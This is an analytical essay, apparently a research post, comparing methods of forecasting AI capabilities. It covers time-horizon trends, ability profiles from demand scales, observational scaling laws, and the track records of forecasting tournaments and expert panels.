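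Back-tests also favor exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Kwa and colleagues also showed that the trend for 2023 to 2025 models, measured without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019.

The Epoch Capabilities Index had a similar break. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year since. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, the faster rate predicts 167 for September 2026 and the slower rate predicts 159. GPT-6 Astra's two published scores, 166 and 169, are within two points of the faster prediction, or less than two months of progress at that rate. A forecast that ignored the break would have been 7 to 10 points too low, which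 is at least ten months of progress at the slower rate.

Individual forecasters have mostly been too cautious about horizons. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Her median was already above what the long-run trend implied, but by March she thought it much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours in September is already at the top of her original range. Her new guess may be a bit high, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow from 40 hours in September to about 80 by the end of December.

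*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a narrower forecast that failed faster, for tasks that a model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its researchers had predicted that the time horizon on these tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, a level they had expected around the end of 2029. It arrived about three years early, within months of the last data point.

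Forecasters who assumed that the trend would accelerate have instead overestimated progress. In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion started by tdo (2025), readers compared AI 2027's curve with GPT-5. The curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. METR's later figures for models released in 2025 were all well below two hours. AI 2027 also predicted a score of 85% on a benchmark of software fixes by the end of August 2025, but the best score then was about 75%.

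So the best rule over this period was to assume that the recent growth rate would hold. This amounts to only one test of the rule, because all these measures cover the same two years and many of the same models. The rule also gives no warning of when the growth rate will next change. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. While this kind of training used a tiny share of a company's computing power, the company could expand it much faster than it could expand its total computing power. Raising the share from 1% to 50% multiplies the computing power used for this training by 50, but a company can do that only once. The November update shows no clear slowdown yet.

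Kwa and colleagues' forecast shows how much a change in trend can matter. Their 80% interval for when AI would reach a one-month horizon began in mid-2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is right and the latest pace holds, AI will get there around April 2027. They had said that their interval left out changes in the trend, which accounted for much of their real uncertainty. People who copied the interval without this caveat got a much more confident forecast than the one METR made.

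### Which horizon would be AGI?

Even a perfect trend line wouldn't give a date for AGI. In the July interview, Toby Ord pointed out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. There are arguments for several values, and in a forecast that starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, the choice among them moves the date by years.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
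|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | May 2029 | End of 2031 |

Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They also cite Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outdo most experts at any month-long task could found companies and make scientific discoveries. But they say their own forecast covers only software tasks, and they note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon.

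Cotra suggests that a much shorter horizon might be enough, because a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, unlike the debugging of a single error, which can't usefully be split among five people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage while others carried out the pieces, and together they might complete projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

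The disagreement is about how work is organized, so measuring horizons more precisely wouldn't settle it. A longer horizon also wouldn't cover abilities that the tasks leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI reports that none of six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier round in October had found the models strong at coding and data analysis but weak at designing informative experiments. Rankings also differ between benchmarks. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it by three points in software engineering.

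A forecaster who picks a value on a continuous measure, such as 167 hours or 180 points, and calls it AGI is again treating progress as a sequence of stages. The forecast assumes that every other ability will arrive along with the ones measured. The trend supports a much narrower prediction, such as when a model will complete half of a set of month-long software tasks. Forecasts about bookkeeping or laboratory work need evidence from those kinds of work.

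## Forecasting with ability profiles and separate task forecasts

Forecasters who want to predict how well AI will do bookkeeping or laboratory work can track abilities separately instead of merging them into one trend. Some use statistical methods, measuring a model on each ability and comparing its scores with what a task requires. Others ask people to forecast each result separately. Forecasters have mostly used the statistical methods to predict how existing models will do on new tasks, while the human forecasts are about models that don't exist yet.

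### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it. The puzzle might rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on working with quantities.

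GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings those people agreed on. The researchers then gave all the questions to 15 language models. To find a model's level on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one on that scale, plotted success against demand, and found the demand at which the model succeeded half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

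That level is more stable than a test score. Llama got 62% of those natural science questions right. If someone added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, Llama's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the level also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

The simplest way to predict whether a model will succeed is to check whether any demand exceeds its ability. A model at level 4 in logic and level 2 in understanding other minds will probably fail a question that demands level 1 in logic and level 4 in understanding other minds, whatever its average ability. For their main test, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method, training a small statistical model for each language model on the 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this method with two baselines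 that worked from the text of the question: a fine-tuned language model and a simpler method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

The table shows each method's average AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the questions came from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
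|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks and only slightly better on unfamiliar ones. Their advantage was larger on entirely new benchmarks, which are closer to what a forecaster faces. On those benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the baselines.

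Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure appears to be the AUROC for the two models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 and 0.82.

The predictions were less reliable for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because there were too few very hard questions, since it's difficult to learn when a model fails if it rarely does. The study also used only text questions, so we can't tell from it whether profiles would predict performance on a freelance design project or a week of work by an agent. It was published in Nature on April 1, 2026,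 according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), and by then there were much stronger models than the ones it tested.

The scales are still useful for resolving disputes about what AI can do. Microsoft points out that a model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. Someone who treats reasoning as a stage that AI either has or hasn't reached will find evidence for both views.

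### Predicting one test from other tests

Researchers can also look for a few underlying abilities in models' existing scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected eight benchmark scores for each of 77 models. They used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. The best single combination, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasized mathematics and coding, and a third that mostly reflected programming, raised this to about 97%.

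Call a model's values on these combinations $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. Its expected score on some other, harder test is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)}}.$$

The researchers estimate the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ from models that have already taken the harder test. They call the result an observational scaling law because it uses models that other people have trained. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from training computation. This works well within one family of models but less well across families, because some developers get much more ability from the same amount of computation.

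Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. Its predictions were much better than those based on training computation, even on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. It could often predict where performance would start to rise sharply from models that scored only slightly above chance. In a separate test, it used the results of much weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, and programming ability was a major factor in the prediction. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate, which is better evidence for the method than a good fit to old data.

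But three components can't capture an ability that none of the eight benchmarks tests. If a model is bad at transcribing music, its scores on science questions and short programs may not show it.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the main component is largely a stand-in for the model's size, which is another weakness. His method lets size influence abilities but estimates them separately from size, and it allows for errors in the benchmarks. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the observational laws. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a related statistical model that gives a range for a language model's score on a test it hasn't taken, which is more useful to a forecaster than a single number.

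The largest test over time concerns how much performance developers can get from a given amount of training computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate, for each of six tests, a ceiling that 98% of models with a given amount of training computation would stay below. They then checked whether models from the next few months stayed below the ceiling as often as expected.

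On four tests, including difficult science questions and a broad knowledge exam, the share of newer models that scored above the predicted ceiling was within two percentage points of the forecast. On hard mathematics problems, more newer models exceeded the ceiling than predicted. The ceiling for following instructions also rose, but by less. A forecaster who assumed that training methods would stay the same would therefore have been about right on general knowledge and too pessimistic about mathematics. These results come from models that anyone can download, and the forecasts covered only about three months.

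### Forecasting models that don't exist yet

Ruan and colleagues' method needs a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks before it can predict the model's score on a harder test. The demand scales likewise require running the model on a large set of questions. Both can help a company decide whether to use a model it already has, but neither can predict what models will do in two years unless someone first forecasts those models' abilities.

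In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Using a set of 38 models, they fitted each method to earlier models and tested it on later ones. Some methods predicted the score directly from training computation or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either Ruan and colleagues' first component or a rating based on which chatbot's answers people prefer.

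| Starting point | Intermediate measure | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | First component | 8.2 |
| Release date | People's preferences | 9.5 |
| Training computation | First component | 10.5 |
| Training computation | None | 11.9 |
| Release date | None | 12.5 |
| Training computation | People's preferences | 19.7 |

The winning method reduces each model to one general ability and extends that over time, so it no longer uses a profile. It is essentially a continuous measure with an extra step that converts ability into a test score. Forecasting a whole profile would mean extending several abilities separately using data from few models, and the relationships between those abilities might not last, because new training methods can change them. In Zhou and colleagues' results, increasing model size mainly improved knowledge, while training models to reason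 improved logic and, surprisingly, understanding of other minds.

Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method for their dated forecasts because it relied on preference ratings, which almost every leading model had. They made one forecast for a simple agent setup and another for the best available setup. Results from Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the start of 2026, provide a rough check on their forecasts for two of the tests.

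| Test | Simple setup, forecast for January 2026 | Best setup, forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | About 74% with a simple setup, 81% with a better one |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | About 82% |

The software forecast was 20 points too low for the simple setup and 6 points too high for the best one. The hacking forecast was too low for both. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the benefits of letting models think for longer before answering, and this omission probably explains much of the shortfall. The same weakness led to errors by forecasters who extended the long-run trend in time horizons.

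### Asking people about many separate results

In principle, people can allow for a new training method before it appears in the data. The best long-term test of whether they do is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts worked through four stages, at first alone, then with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams. They competed on the accuracy of their forecasts and the quality of their arguments. Forecasts closed on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

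Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But AI badly surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that occurred by July 2025.

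| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Good forecasters sometimes give an event a 10% chance and then see it happen, but they shouldn't see this four times out of four. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it makes more sense to count them as one or two large surprises.

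Participants expected clean hydrogen and carbon capture to progress faster than they did, so general caution about technology can't explain why they underestimated AI. Superforecasters underestimated AI despite their good record on world events, and the experts' AI forecasts were considerably better, though still not good.

Surveys that look only a year ahead produce feedback much sooner. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and about 400 did. They came fairly close on most benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $16 billion, and the actual figure was about $30 billion. Someone who had asked only about benchmarks would have concluded that the group understood AI progress well. The survey for 2026 added questions on METR's time horizon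 and the Epoch Capabilities Index, but nobody can score it fully until the year is over.

These participants had volunteered and were forecasting only a year ahead, when the best reasoning models were already public, so their success on benchmarks doesn't show that people had learned from the tournament. Extending recent trends for twelve months is much easier than predicting 2025 from 2022.

### The expert panel

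In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. The institute plans to continue it through 2028. The questions cover results that people can check separately, such as AI's share of electricity use and the sales of drugs that AI helped discover. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round on research, hiring and company valuations. The panel also forecasts AGI, but the institute can use the other questions to measure members' accuracy without waiting for AGI.

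In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in September 2026.

This forecast would do fairly well under a simple scoring rule because the experts thought success more likely than not, but it didn't predict the date well. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by the time of the Navier–Stokes proof. Most experts presumably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, so their probability for that date would have been even lower. People who write long-range questions should therefore request probabilities for several dates, so that readers can distinguish accurate timing from a generous deadline.

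Another forecast became outdated even faster. In spring 2026, the experts surveyed by Forecasting Research gave even odds to an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons still holds, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours that September implies an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. AI would then have reached, or nearly reached, the experts' 2030 level within five months.

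The panel may be slow to update, or its members may have expected the trend to break. Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of written explanations for the forecasts. They also found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so the range would remain wide even if the experts resolved all their disagreements.

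### Which abilities forecasters misjudged

The errors do seem to differ by subject, though the forecasts come from different people and years.

| Subject | What forecasters expected | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Olympiad gold and a Millennium Prize problem much later than they came | Too slow |
| Exams in many subjects | Lower scores by 2025 | Too slow |
| Long software tasks | An 80% horizon of eight hours at even odds by 2030 | Probably too slow |
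| Fixing software with the best setup | 87% in January 2026 | Slightly too fast |
| Hacking challenges | At most 66% in January 2026 | Too slow |
| AI companies' revenue | About $16 billion a year at the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Folding laundry | Human level by 2022, in the first AI Impacts survey | Too fast |

Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress in mathematics, where several groups did so using different methods. There is much less evidence about physical work. Earlier forecasts about laundry and radiologists' jobs expected change too soon, but the tournament and the statistical studies mostly used tests that a computer can mark. These tests covered the areas where AI was improving fastest and left out most ordinary work.

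Even so, there is enough of a pattern to rule out correcting every forecast in the same way. Bringing every AI date forward by several years, as a forecaster might after the mathematics results, would have improved the forecasts for the Olympiad but made the one for laundry worse. A forecaster who asks about each task separately can correct one forecast without changing the other, but one who gives a single date for human-level AI can't even tell which part was wrong.

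### The costs of keeping abilities apart

Profiles and long lists of questions are harder to use than one date. If 18 forecasts each have a well-calibrated 80% range, about four results will fall outside their ranges. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 18 fall inside is only about 2%, so someone looking for a surprise will nearly always find one. A company can also nearly always find an ability on which its new model looks impressive.

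It also isn't obvious which abilities to list. Morris and colleagues note that too few categories can hide important strengths and weaknesses, while too many make a profile unwieldy. Psychologists' frameworks have a manageable 10 to 20 categories, but nobody has shown that an AI with high scores on them can do practical work. Lists of job skills are closer to real work, but they can run to about 14,000 entries and may change as AI changes the jobs. A profile based on what people use AI for would be relevant to policy but always lag behind what AI can do.

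*Scales++* (2025) can reduce some of the expense of testing by using 16 demand scales to choose smaller sets of questions. Using fewer scales could also help, since Zhou and colleagues found that six of theirs predicted success almost as well as all 18. But this also means the accuracy of their predictions isn't strong evidence that models have 18 usefully distinct abilities.

The harder problem for a regulator is that a profile doesn't make clear when to act. It may show that a model has reached level 4 in chemistry and level 3 in planning, but someone still has to decide whether that combination calls for safeguards. The demand scales could help, because researchers could rate the steps of a dangerous task and compare the ratings with the model's profile. They would then need to show that the ratings predict success on the real task, not just on questions about it. Anthropic had this difficulty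 with biological weapons.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it predicts | How soon someone can score it | Record so far | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-date questions | One date for many abilities | Usually after years or decades | Dates have moved a lot, and almost none have resolved | The slowest ability or the wording decides the date |
| Milestone chains | A series of dates, each depending on the last | At the first milestone, or sooner from partial progress | AI 2027's team put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace | An early error affects every later date |
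| Continuous measures | The level of one score at a given time | Within months | The recent time-horizon trend was close over 17 months, and the long-run trend was about a year late | The trend can break, and other abilities may not follow it |
| Ability profiles | Whether a known model will succeed at a new task | As soon as the model tries it | AUROC of 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks | They need a separate forecast of future models' abilities |
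| Separate task questions | The chance of each result by a given date | From months to decades | Large underestimates in mathematics, and better results one year ahead | They miss whatever nobody thought to ask |

Nobody has scored all five approaches on the same outcomes. Any claim that one forecasts better than another is therefore inferred from separate records, which cover different periods and questions of very different difficulty. For example, an AUROC for known models can't be compared with a missed date for the Olympiad. Pimpale and colleagues tested their six statistical methods on the same scores, but they didn't include human forecasters, milestone chains or AGI dates.

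Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions systematically compare influential models' predictions with what happens. A fair contest could start with 50 results from many kinds of work, due over the next one to three years. Forecasters using each approach would give a probability for every result in advance, and the organizers would compare their Brier scores. People who forecast only an AGI date could take part, but they would first have to say how likely each result is to occur before AGI arrives. They would then be stating their assumptions about which abilities arrive together and in what order, which they can leave out when they give only a date.
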